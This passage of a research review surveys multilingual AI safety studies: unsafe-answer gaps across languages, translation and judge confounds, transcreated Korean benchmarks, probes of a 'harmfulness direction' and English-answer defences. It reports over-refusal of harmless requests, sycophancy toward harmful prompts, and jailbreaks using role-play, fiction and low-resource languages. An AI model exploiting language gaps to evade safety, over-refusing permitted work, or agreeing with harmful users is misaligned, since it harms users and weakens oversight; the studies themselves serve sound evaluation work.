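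One of Welo Data's headline findings was that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If the Indo-European rate were 30%, the rate in the other two families would be about 41% to 45%. Migone again found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families and that the pattern was broadly similar across models. But the families' ranking by risk overlapped with their amount of garbled text, which may have produced some of the pattern.

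The differences between models in this pattern remained under every control that Migone applied, which makes sense because all ten models received the same translated prompts. A broken prompt in Dinka could raise or lower every model's score, but it wouldn't easily explain why one model struggled with Dinka much more than another. Models can still react differently to nonsense, so this argument isn't conclusive. The evidence that models have different weaknesses is stronger than the evidence that any particular language family is dangerous.

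Garbled prompts often make a model look safer. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared machine and human translation in longer conversations with commercial models. Human translation raised the rate of harmful answers by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu. The researchers concluded that poor machine translation, not better safety training, had kept the rates down.

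Safety results also depend on how well the model understands the language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) measured both comprehension and safety. Aya 101, a multilingual model, gave harmful answers 35 points less often in Yoruba than in English, but it seemed safe because it mostly didn't understand Yoruba, with a comprehension score of only 0.28.

One way to control for bad translations is to discard them and see whether the result changes. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of models that can call outside tools, did this with 296 HarmBench requests. Two judge models checked whether each translation kept the requested action, target, constraints and level of detail, and a third applied a stricter test in the lower-resource languages. On the translations that passed, harm in Igbo and Swahili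 still rose for closed models and models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, and still fell for models with 3 to 14 billion. The harm figures cover only answers given after a model had called a tool, so they aren't ordinary unsafe rates. Harm may have fallen for the smaller models because they were too weak in Igbo and Swahili to give useful help.

Filtering skews the test towards requests that are easy to translate. A better translation system would leave fewer to discard. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared translations by GPT-5.2 with those by the open system NLLB in 40 languages, and a judge model, GPT-5.4, preferred GPT-5.2's about 95% of the time. GPT-5.4 may favour the style of a closely related model, but the margin is large.

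### Can the judge read the answer?

Judge models have the same trouble with low-resource languages as the models they judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language technology research, and found 650 papers that mentioned judge models. Only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and four of those dealt with safety or toxicity. Most relied on a single judge. The survey found that researchers tended to trust judges too much and to overestimate performance in low-resource languages.

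*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another about what counts as safe, regardless of language. They agreed more on whether a model had refused a request about violence, since a refusal is easy to spot. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a test in 28 languages in which judge models had difficulty with harm that depends on context, such as subtle bias.

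Some specialised safety judges now cover up to 119 languages, but their multilingual training data is mostly machine-translated English. A judge trained on it may handle translated prompts better than answers that a native speaker would find offensive.

Translating the answers into English before judging removes the need for a multilingual judge, but the translation can introduce errors. If an answer in Hausa warns the user not to open a neighbour's letters and the English version drops the "not", safe advice will look harmful. The translation can also hide harm by replacing an ethnic slur with a neutral word.

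*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that in preliminary tests, GPT-4o judged answers more accurately in the original language than in translation. But the study's languages included Spanish, Korean and Bengali, all of which GPT-4o reads fairly well. Translation may still work better for languages that the judge barely knows.

In the same study, native speakers labeled 100 answers per language. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English, so even native speakers disagree about harm. These scores measure agreement between annotators, not the judge's accuracy.

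Welo Data reports "high agreement" between its grader and human experts but gives no figures for individual languages. These figures matter because the grader's errors alone can create a gap between languages. Suppose a model is unsafe 5% of the time in every language, and the grader catches 90% of the harmful answers. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers in English and 18% in Lao, the measured unsafe rates will be about 6% and 22%. The second figure is close to the lowest average in Migone's study. The grader is unlikely to have been that inaccurate in all 78 languages, but it could have been in some.

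The number of labels can also affect the measured unsafe rate. Deng and colleagues had a separate label for invalid answers, while Welo Data's grader had to label every answer safe or unsafe, including broken ones. *IndicSafe* (2026), which tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, classed 18.7% of answers as unsafe and another 12.4% as ambiguous. If each ambiguous answer had been labelled safe or unsafe instead, the unsafe rate could have been anywhere from 18.7% to 31.1%.

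### A test without written answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or propose something harmful. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it without asking models to write anything. They argue that when a model writes an open-ended answer in a low-resource language, a reader can't reliably tell whether it is agreeing with a harmful idea or producing nonsense.

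For each prompt, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that refused or disagreed. They then calculated how likely the model was to produce each reply:

S(x, y) = (1/N) × [log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(t_N | x, t₁ … t_N₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and t₁ to t_N are the reply's tokens. Dividing by N gives an average per token, so a reply doesn't score lower just because it is long. If the agreeing reply scores higher, the model counts as sycophantic on that prompt.

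The test covered 33 topics, 38 languages and six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, for a total of 1.1 million comparisons. Shah and colleagues divided the languages into 19 high-resource ones, 14 low-resource ones such as Hindi and Tamil, and five "zero-shot" ones that hardly appear in instruction training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
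|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models were more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages. The increase was about the same for neutral topics as for dangerous ones such as illegal activities. For Qwen, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on dangerous ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on dangerous topics in these languages.

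The method avoids the need to read broken answers, but it doesn't fully separate safety from language ability. A model that understood no Khmer would choose between the two replies more or less at random, so its sycophancy rate would drift towards 50%. Most of the zero-shot rates are between 35% and 57%, which is roughly what a loss of understanding would produce. A loss of understanding would also affect harmless and dangerous topics alike, as in the results.

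On safety-critical topics, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which guessing alone doesn't explain. The preference may reflect agreement with the harmful prompts, or the agreeing replies may have had more familiar wording. Researchers could check by scoring the same two replies after an unrelated prompt. If the preference remained, it would have little to do with the request.

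Shah and colleagues attribute the failures partly to how models split words into tokens. Khmer words break into many small pieces, which may keep the model from connecting them with what it learned about harm. Sarvam-M, an Indian model with tokens suited to Indian scripts, showed no extra sycophancy in the low-resource group but did badly in the zero-shot languages. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, but Sarvam-M was also trained on more data in Indian languages, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

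### Comparing the results with near-zero gaps

The conditional measure could explain much of the conflict with the MultiJail replication by Lee and colleagues. If failures in different languages were independent, the replication's conditional rate would equal its overall unsafe rate in low-resource languages, 24.5%. That is within Migone's range, even though the replication's gap is only 2.3 points. The true conditional rate would be lower, because some prompts tend to fail in every language.

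But the measure can't be the whole explanation, because Welo Data also found ordinary gaps of up to 25 points. The languages are probably another large part of it, since two of MultiJail's three low-resource languages, Bengali and Swahili, count as medium-resource on Welo Data's public leaderboard. Native speakers translated MultiJail, while software translated the 79-language test. The ten models are also probably older than those Lee and colleagues tested, which included models as recent as GPT-5.2, because Welo Data had published its results by December 2025.

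Results for a single model, Llama 3.1-8B, show how much the choice of language and test matters.

| Test | Languages compared with English or high-resource languages | Change in harmful answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | +17.4 |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba, Tagalog | +9.3 |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Nigerian Pidgin | +12 |
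| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Yoruba | −23 |

In the second test, Llama gave at least five unsafe answers to 75 requests in Yoruba and none in English. In the last test, it gave far fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, which the researchers attributed to its poor comprehension of Yoruba. Both results may be correct, since the prompts and judges differed, but neither reliably measures how safe the model is for Yoruba speakers.

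Welo Data's leaderboard, which covers nine models in 51 languages, is no better for estimating the typical gap. The company chose its 50 prompts to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages, and favoured low-resource languages where the gap had been largest. This selection partly explains why the company reported that every model became less safe outside English. The leaderboard also translates every answer back into English before judging it.

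For a more convincing test, researchers would run the newest models in a random sample of the 78 languages and have native speakers check the prompts and some of the answers. They would count invalid answers separately and report failures in both directions, including requests that were unsafe only in English. If large gaps remained in languages such as Dinka or Lao, the near-zero results would apply only to better-supported languages. Migone's high rates would more likely be due to garbled text and unreliable judges if most of the gaps disappeared.

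## Translated words or a rebuilt scenario in Korean security tests

Even a flawless translation can produce an odd test item, because it changes the words but not the scenario. Suppose an English test of advice about fraud includes this question: "A caller says he is from the IRS and wants my mother in Ohio to pay a $500 tax bill in gift cards. Should she pay?" A Korean translation still has the IRS, Ohio and the gift cards, although few people in Korea will ever get such a call.

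Transcreation rewrites the item using another country's places, institutions and threats. In a Korean version, the caller might claim to be a prosecutor in Seoul and tell a mother in Daegu to move her savings into a "safe account". The right advice is the same, but this item tests whether the model recognises a fraud that Koreans encounter.

If a model does worse on the transcreated item than on the English original, the cause may be the language, the setting or both. Separating the two effects requires more versions of each item, which Lee and colleagues built for ROK-FORTRESS, their May 2026 benchmark (ROK stands for Republic of Korea).

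### Four versions of one request

The benchmark has 1,235 harmful requests: 389 about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, 382 about crime and fraud, 370 about political violence and 94 about sensitive military or infrastructure information. Most use jailbreak tactics such as role-play or a fictional story. Of these requests, 670 are tied to a particular country and come in four versions.

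| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | Original | Korean places and institutions, described in English |
| Korean | Translation | Full transcreation |

The other 565 mention no particular country, so they have only an English and a Korean version.

Native Korean speakers wrote the Korean versions without AI tools. They replaced each American agency or place with a Korean one of similar role and scale, then translated the result back into English to check it. The harmful aim stays the same in all four versions. This is narrower than the transcreation in the fraud example, where the method of the fraud also changed.

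Lee and colleagues tested 14 models, ten from American, Chinese and French companies and four from Korean ones.

### Scoring an answer

Each request has its own checklist of up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains a specific piece of harmful information. Each question has a weight from 1 to 3, which depends on how dangerous that kind of information is. The score of one answer is

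r = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is a question's weight, and y is 1 if the answer contains the information and 0 if it doesn't. A refusal scores zero. A model's harm score is its average r, multiplied by 100.

Suppose a checklist has six items weighted 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. An answer with both 1-point items and one 2-point item scores 4/12, or 33%. An answer with only one 3-point item scores 3/12, or 25%, although it may be more dangerous.

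Three judge models (HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2) decided each checklist question by majority vote. To check them, two people labelled 1,489 questions and agreed on 94% of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.87, and the panel's agreement with their consensus was 0.74. The 0.74 is probably slightly too high, because Lee and colleagues used the same labels to choose the panel from 2,024 possible ones. All three judges were also among the models tested.

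Individual judges mostly agreed less with the human labels in Korean than in English, so they could have missed harm in the Korean answers. The human labels offer some reassurance, because all five models they covered scored lower in Korean, though only two of the differences were statistically significant.

### Language against setting

Switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by an average of 10.2 points, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by an average of 4.5. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of language on requests not tied to a country and the effect of setting on the others. Language had the larger effect, but the exact ratio means little because the two averages come from different requests.

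The table gives the fall for each model, leaving out refusals. A negative number means the score rose. The last four models are Korean.

| Model | Fall from English to Korean | Fall from American to Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| o4-mini | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.9 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3 | 5.9 |
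| Kimi K2 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 | −3.0 | 6.4 |
| K-EXAONE | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 19.0 | 5.0 |
| Kanana 2 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Solar Open | 4.4 | 2.7 |

With refusals excluded, the averages are 9.9 and 3.8, nearly the same as with them included, so a higher refusal rate in Korean appears to explain little of the fall. It may explain more than this comparison shows, because if models refuse the worst requests more often in Korean, the requests they still answer will be milder.

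For K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching to Korean changed the result by about seven points less when the scenario was already set in Korea. One possible reason is that either cue is enough to make these models cautious, so a second adds less. The other two Korean models didn't show this pattern.

The averages also hide many reversals. Lee and colleagues found 1,048 cases in which a model refused a request in one language and answered it in the other. In about a third, the model refused the English version and answered the Korean one. Changing the setting also shifted responses in both directions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a weapons request set in Dallas but refused it when the city was Incheon. Llama 4 refused a smuggling request about the US-Mexico border but answered the same request about China and Korea, a failure that a test would have missed if it had only translated the American original.

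Korean speakers also got less help with harmless requests. The test pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. The closed models (those whose weights are not public) refused 7.0% of the harmless requests in the original English and 14.7% in the fully transcreated Korean. Part of the apparent safety improvement in Korean therefore comes from the models refusing more Korean requests in general, including harmless ones.

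### Half as many characters

Lee and colleagues report that Korean answers were about half as long as English ones. Answers to harmful requests averaged 1,651 characters in Korean and 3,574 in English, not counting spaces.

An answer's length can affect its harm score because the score adds up items on a checklist. If a model gives six pieces of harmful information in English and only the first three in Korean, its score may fall by half. The lower score is accurate because the Korean answer is less harmful, but the cause would be brevity rather than safety training, and a user might get the other three pieces by asking for more detail.

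Characters are a poor measure of content, though, because Korean groups two or more letters into a syllable block that counts as one character. "Providers must not release a high-risk system before an independent body has assessed it" has 76 characters, counting the full stop but not the spaces. A Korean translation, 독립 기관이 평가하기 전에는 제공자가 고위험 시스템을 출시해서는 안 된다, has 32, or 42% as many. The Korean answers had 46% as many characters as the English ones, so they may have contained just as much. Answers to the harmless twins shrank slightly more, to 43%, so there is no sign that models cut harmful answers short in particular.

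Counting tokens gives the opposite result, with longer answers in Korean. That isn't a fair measure either, since models usually split Korean into more tokens.

Lee and colleagues also rescored the answers by whether they contained any harmful item. The Korean answers still scored lower, which suggests that brevity does not fully explain the difference, because a short answer can easily contain one item. Bilingual readers could check this more directly by counting the distinct facts in a sample of answers.

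### Jailbreaks made in English

The requests themselves may be a better explanation. Red-teamers had refined the jailbreaks over many attempts on Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama. A trick that depends on English wording or an American cultural reference may stop working in Korean even if the translation is accurate.

To test this, Lee and colleagues reduced every request to one or two plain sentences without any tactics, and counted how many each model answered. On average, models answered 9.6% of these requests. The difference between languages shrank to 0.9 points, though this isn't directly comparable with the earlier 10.2, which measured the harm in the answers instead of the share of requests answered. The results for each group of models are more informative. The five closed models still answered fewer requests in Korean, by 4.5 points, while the five open models from outside Korea answered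 more, by 6.0 points.

For the open models, the low Korean scores in the main test mostly show that English jailbreaks work badly in Korean. An attacker who writes in Korean from the start wouldn't have that problem. The closed models seem safer in Korean however the request is worded.

Lee and colleagues discuss two other Korean studies that found the opposite of their own main result. In *CAGE*, requests adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations. *KSAFE-MM*, which adds images, also found that Korean content made attacks more successful. The *KSAFE-MM* developers wrote new requests about sensitive parts of Korean history and society, while Lee and colleagues only changed the names in American requests.

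The obvious missing experiment is the reverse one, in which Korean red-teamers write jailbreaks in Korean, refine them on Korean models and have them translated into English. If the English versions then scored lower, that would show that translation itself weakens jailbreaks.

### Three kinds of text in LinguaSafe

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines translated, transcreated and native items in a benchmark of 45,000 entries in 12 languages. The native text came from forums, social media and speakers of each language. For the rest, software translated English items, a language model graded and revised the translations, and human reviewers corrected them. The reviewers adapted names, addresses, phone numbers, currencies and idioms. They could make an item more harmful than the English original but not less harmful, which could make models look somewhat less safe outside English.

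Ning and colleagues argue that translated text draws out much less harm than native text, but they didn't test this. They cite *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues of toxic language in 17 languages, and don't give separate results for the three kinds of item in their own benchmark.

Even separate results would be hard to interpret, because the native items aren't versions of the translated ones. Ning and colleagues also used two safety models to filter the native text for harmful content. This filter would probably have removed any local insult or threat that the models didn't recognise, although such content is the main reason to collect native text.

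The table shows some of the scores, which combine a model's result on a multiple-choice test of recognising unsafe requests with its unsafe rate. Lower scores are better, and all the models date from 2024.

| Model | English | Hungarian | Thai | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 28.3 | 5.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 30.5 | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 27.5 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
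| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6 | 26.7 | 20.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 34.3 | 38.7 | 47.0 |

Claude's score, where lower is better, is almost five times as high in Hungarian as in Thai. Claude probably had a real weakness in Hungarian. The two languages have different native items, so the Hungarian ones might be harder, but six of the nine models in the full results did better in Hungarian than in Thai. Claude's very good Thai score also has a drawback, because Claude was quick to treat harmless Thai requests as harmful, much as the closed models were in Korean.

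### Translation as a controlled probe

Some researchers deliberately translate a test's wording and leave its scenario unchanged. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, describe translation as a "controlled probe" of where safety training fails outside English. If only the language of a request changes, a difference in the answers should come from the language. The researchers also call translated tests a necessary but insufficient first step.

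Their benchmark, CompositeHarm, has 280 English requests, half from a collection of deliberate attacks and half from one about harms in everyday contexts. The translation model NLLB translated them into five Indian languages, and student reviewers who knew the languages corrected the translations. Three open models answered the requests, and a judge model recorded whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table gives averages across the three models, and its last column is the remainder.

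| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Harmful answers were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. Much of the increase came from one small model, Llama 3 8B, whose rate passed 45% in both languages. The result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that open models answered more plain requests in Korean than in English.

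Shukla and colleagues' explanations are less convincing. They attribute the failures to linguistic distance from English. Gujarati is closely related to Hindi and Marathi but did much worse than either, while Kannada, which belongs to a different language family, did about as badly as Gujarati. The amount and quality of training text, or the quality of the translations, might explain the pattern better.

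They also treat the answers in the last column as a sign that safety breaks down outside English. One model, for instance, responded to a harmful request in Kannada with facts about the Kannada language. Such answers are a problem for a test that counts only refusals and harmful answers. But their share was the same in English as in Gujarati, and higher in English than in Hindi or Marathi, so the figures don't show that switching from English caused them.

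A probe is controlled only if the translation keeps everything else fixed. The students checked whether it did, but Shukla and colleagues don't report how many errors the students found or how many remained.

### Four chatbots in English and Persian

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared chatbots in English and Persian between 9 and 30 March 2026, during the Iran war. Its report, *Lost in Translation* (July 2026), covers GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. ADL staff wrote eight questions about the war and about Jews, some based on a conspiracy theory, and asked each model every question ten times in each language. ADL reports 800 answers in total, but eight questions, ten repeats, four models and two languages make 640.

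All four chatbots rejected antisemitic ideas less clearly in Persian than in English. Asked whether President Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok said in English that this was a conspiracy theory with no credible evidence. In Persian, one of its answers said he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense". The Persian answers were also shorter and less up to date. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian. In Persian, Gemini discussed American involvement in the war as a hypothetical. The most likely reason is that the chatbots searched the web for the English questions but not for the Persian ones, though ADL says the cause is unclear.

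Translation can change a test item, as one ADL question shows. It included the Persian insult یهودی صفت, which ADL translates as "Jewlike". The Persian term is a familiar derogatory adjective, but "Jewlike" is hardly a word in English, so it stands out. Gemini called it an antisemitic trope in English, but mostly treated the Persian version as a question about foreign policy. The model should have noticed the insult in either language, but it was much easier to notice in English.

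The analysis also depended on translation. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker reviewed only 20 of them. ADL's researchers then looked for themes in the answers, starting from summaries by GPT-4.1. Much of their case concerns hedging and softened language, where machine translation can shift the framing. The missing links and the outdated account of the war are the firmest results because they don't depend on tone.

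ADL is an advocacy body with a stake in the findings. Its accompanying press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), called on AI companies to audit their models in every language they support. ADL chose the questions, judged the answers by what it calls a "Western framework", and didn't report how many answers failed. One of the English answers it presents as better cites ADL as an authority. The quoted answers still show real differences, but the test can't show how common they are, or whether chatbots are equally evasive in Persian about prejudice against other groups.

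### Comparing languages and finding local harms

Translated items are the easiest to compare between languages, because a model gets the same request each time. But they keep the assumptions of the country they came from. Translating an American list would not have produced the Persian insult, because there was no English word to translate.

Items written natively in each language can cover local dangers, but they make languages hard to compare. If a model fails 10% of native Persian items and 5% of native Korean ones, it may be less safe in Persian, or the Persian items may be harder. Transcreation is a compromise that keeps each item's harmful aim and makes the setting local, but it still starts from dangers identified in another country.

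The work is also slow: Lee and colleagues' translators needed 10 to 25 minutes for a task that didn't involve a specific country and 30 to 60 minutes for one that did. At that pace, the whole benchmark would take about 430 to 900 hours per language, not counting review, and few developers would pay for that in 78 languages.

A cheaper design would use a shared set of translated items and a smaller native set for each language, and report the two separately. Mustafa and Wu's review of 37 benchmarks found that many already mix their sources. A single combined score, however, loses the benefit of both. Native items can't be used to rank languages, but they can be used to rank models within a language. Suppose model A fails 3% of the translated Persian items and 12% of the native ones, while model B fails 5% and 6%. The translated set alone would favour A, but B would be the safer choice for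 people who write in Persian.

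## Whether models recognise harm in other languages, and whether translating into English protects them

A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili may not have recognised the Swahili request as harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and complied anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, but a model that misses the harm needs to learn more Swahili, while one that recognises it may need only a small adjustment.

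### Reading harm from inside a model

As a model reads a request, each layer turns every token into a new list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to the activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether the request is harmful. If a probe can separate harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones, the activations contain that information, regardless of how the model answers.

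Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, probed three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study covered 23 languages, six of them low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests, translated from English by Google Translate. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones.

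To build the probe, Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a list of numbers, v, which they call the harmfulness direction. The harmfulness score of a request x is

s(x) = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

where h₁ to h_d are the activations at the request's last token in one middle layer. The direction also affects behaviour. When the researchers removed it from the activations, refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two.

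The direction was computed without data from low-resource languages, but it still separated harmful from harmless requests in them. In most languages, a random harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. This was true even in some languages where the models rarely refused.

Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, which may be why the models didn't refuse them. For example, a model that refuses only requests scoring above 5 would not refuse a harmful request that scores 5 or lower in a low-resource language.

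| Language | Harmless request | Harmful request | Refuses the harmful one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Burmese | −1 | 4 | No |

A probe with a cut-off of 2 would sort all four of these invented requests correctly, but the harmful Burmese request scores below the model's own cut-off and gets through. Consistent with this, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations made the models refuse more often, and low-resource languages needed a larger addition.

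The harmful requests came from sets of attacks such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. These collections also differ in topic and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences rather than harm.

### Restoring refusals

Aziz and colleagues then built a gate that adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when a classifier labels a request harmful, and removes it otherwise. They fitted the classifier to the high-resource data plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The gate does not change the model's weights. The table shows averages over the six low-resource languages.

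| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

Across the three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, about halfway to the rate for high-resource languages. The gate increased response time by only 0.7% to 2.2%, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The target-language examples mattered most for Llama, which refused 24.3% of harmful requests without them, less than its starting rate.

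The gate also worked on IndoSafety, a set of requests in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. Refusal rates rose by 44 to 74 percentage points, so the effect doesn't depend on the requests being machine-translated.

The causes of the remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of them. In Qwen, the classifier had detected the harm in 68% of them, but the model complied even after the gate added the direction. In Amharic, Qwen answered more than half of all harmful requests despite the correct label and the push towards refusal. "Action failure" is a fair description of these cases, but a stronger harm signal doesn't fix them.

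The refusal rates are probably a little too high. People who checked 600 of the judge model's labels agreed with 92.5% of them, and most of the errors were harmful answers labelled as refusals. The gate needs access to a model's activations, so only the developer could use it on a closed model.

### Where the meaning itself is lost

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tests probes on a harder task. Each of its 385 harmful requests has a harmless counterpart with the same sentence structure and length, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising a style. The paper tests Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both of which Aziz and colleagues also used, and Aya Expanse 8B. The benchmark covers 18 languages and includes several altered forms of each request, but the results below are for ordinary translations.

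For most of the languages, including Hindi, Indonesian and Swahili, the probes detected harm well even where the models often complied with harmful requests. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation, meaning that the model represents the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. The probes did worse for the languages with the least training data, and for Yoruba and Zulu they were close to guessing in the later layers. In this second type of failure, the model doesn't recover the meaning of the request, so it has no representation of the harm to trigger a refusal.

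The two studies agree on the first type. In both, the refusal mechanism is intact outside English but often gets a signal too weak to trigger it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues offer indirect support from closed models. Those that refused one kind of harm in the MultiJail prompts generally refused the others, as one would expect if a single mechanism produced most refusals.

The findings conflict for Yoruba, where Aziz and colleagues could still detect harmfulness well above chance. Their probe read a middle layer, so the information may be present there and fade in later layers. The probe may instead have relied on differences in topic and style that the matched twins remove. Running it on the twins would help distinguish between these explanations.

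Ifebi and colleagues measured activations without changing them, so their results are correlations. They also used Google Translate throughout. If it garbled some of the Yoruba requests, the model may have missed the harm because little of it was left in the text.

### Do models translate into English internally?

English safety training clearly doesn't give all languages roughly equal protection, which suggests that models don't internally translate every request into English. There is good evidence, though, that they do some of their processing in English-like terms.

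*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) provided the first evidence using the logit lens, a method that shows what word a model would write if it stopped at a given layer. When the task was to translate the French *fleur* into Chinese, the early layers gave nothing sensible, later layers gave the English "flower", and still later layers gave the Chinese 花.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the same method to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words such as "the" and "of" usually didn't. In Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first ranged from 41% in Aya 23, which had the most multilingual training, to 71% in Gemma 2.

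The logit lens can show activations only as words, so a concept that belongs to no language might show up as an English word just because English words are the nearest. Schut and colleagues therefore also tried to steer the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding numbers to their activations. Numbers derived from English sentences worked better than those from sentences in the language the model was writing in, which would be surprising if the concepts belonged to no language.

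Factual recall is the case closest to real translation. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models answer factual questions in other languages with a mechanism centred on English, then translate the English answer into the language of the question.

"Translation" describes that last step fairly well, but it is a misleading name for the whole process. The model doesn't compose an English sentence and then translate it, and many words have no English stage. *Do Llamas Work in English?* interprets its results as showing that the model uses a set of concepts biased towards English. There is also no internal English text that a safety team could read or filter.

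Schut and colleagues tested only languages with plenty of digital text, so their results don't establish whether a Khmer or Yoruba request reaches the same English-like states. The lower harmfulness scores suggest that it does so only partly.

### Asking for an answer in English

A developer can use a model's English safety training more directly by changing the language of the conversation. In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the language of the request or the language of the answer matters more. The table shows, for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, how often two small models gave harmful answers to the MultiJail requests.

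| Language of request | Language of answer | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek LLM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Low-resource | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| English | Low-resource | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Low-resource | English | 2.9% | 4.1% |

Putting the request in English reduced harmful answers somewhat for Llama and hardly at all for DeepSeek, although both models should recognise harm best in English. Having the models answer in English removed most of the harmful answers. This suggests that the models struggled mainly to refuse in Swahili, rather than to understand Swahili requests, which fits the action-failure account. The figures cover only requests for which the models used the right language in all three settings, so they may not represent the full set.

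Telling the models to think and answer in English cut harmful answers in the low-resource languages from 25.1% to 5.4% for Llama and from 29.7% to 12.4% for DeepSeek. This requires no training, but the user gets an answer in English instead of the language they used. Translating it back takes more time and can introduce errors.

The method also relies on English being the model's safest language, which isn't true of every model. Grok failed most often in English on the MultiJail prompts, so switching a Bengali conversation into English could make it give harmful answers more often.

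### Screening a translation

A service can also use separate software to translate each request into English before a filter decides whether the model may answer. This is appealing because many filters miss harm in other languages. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a multilingual filter, found that several other filters looked accurate on multilingual tests partly because they flagged too little outside English.

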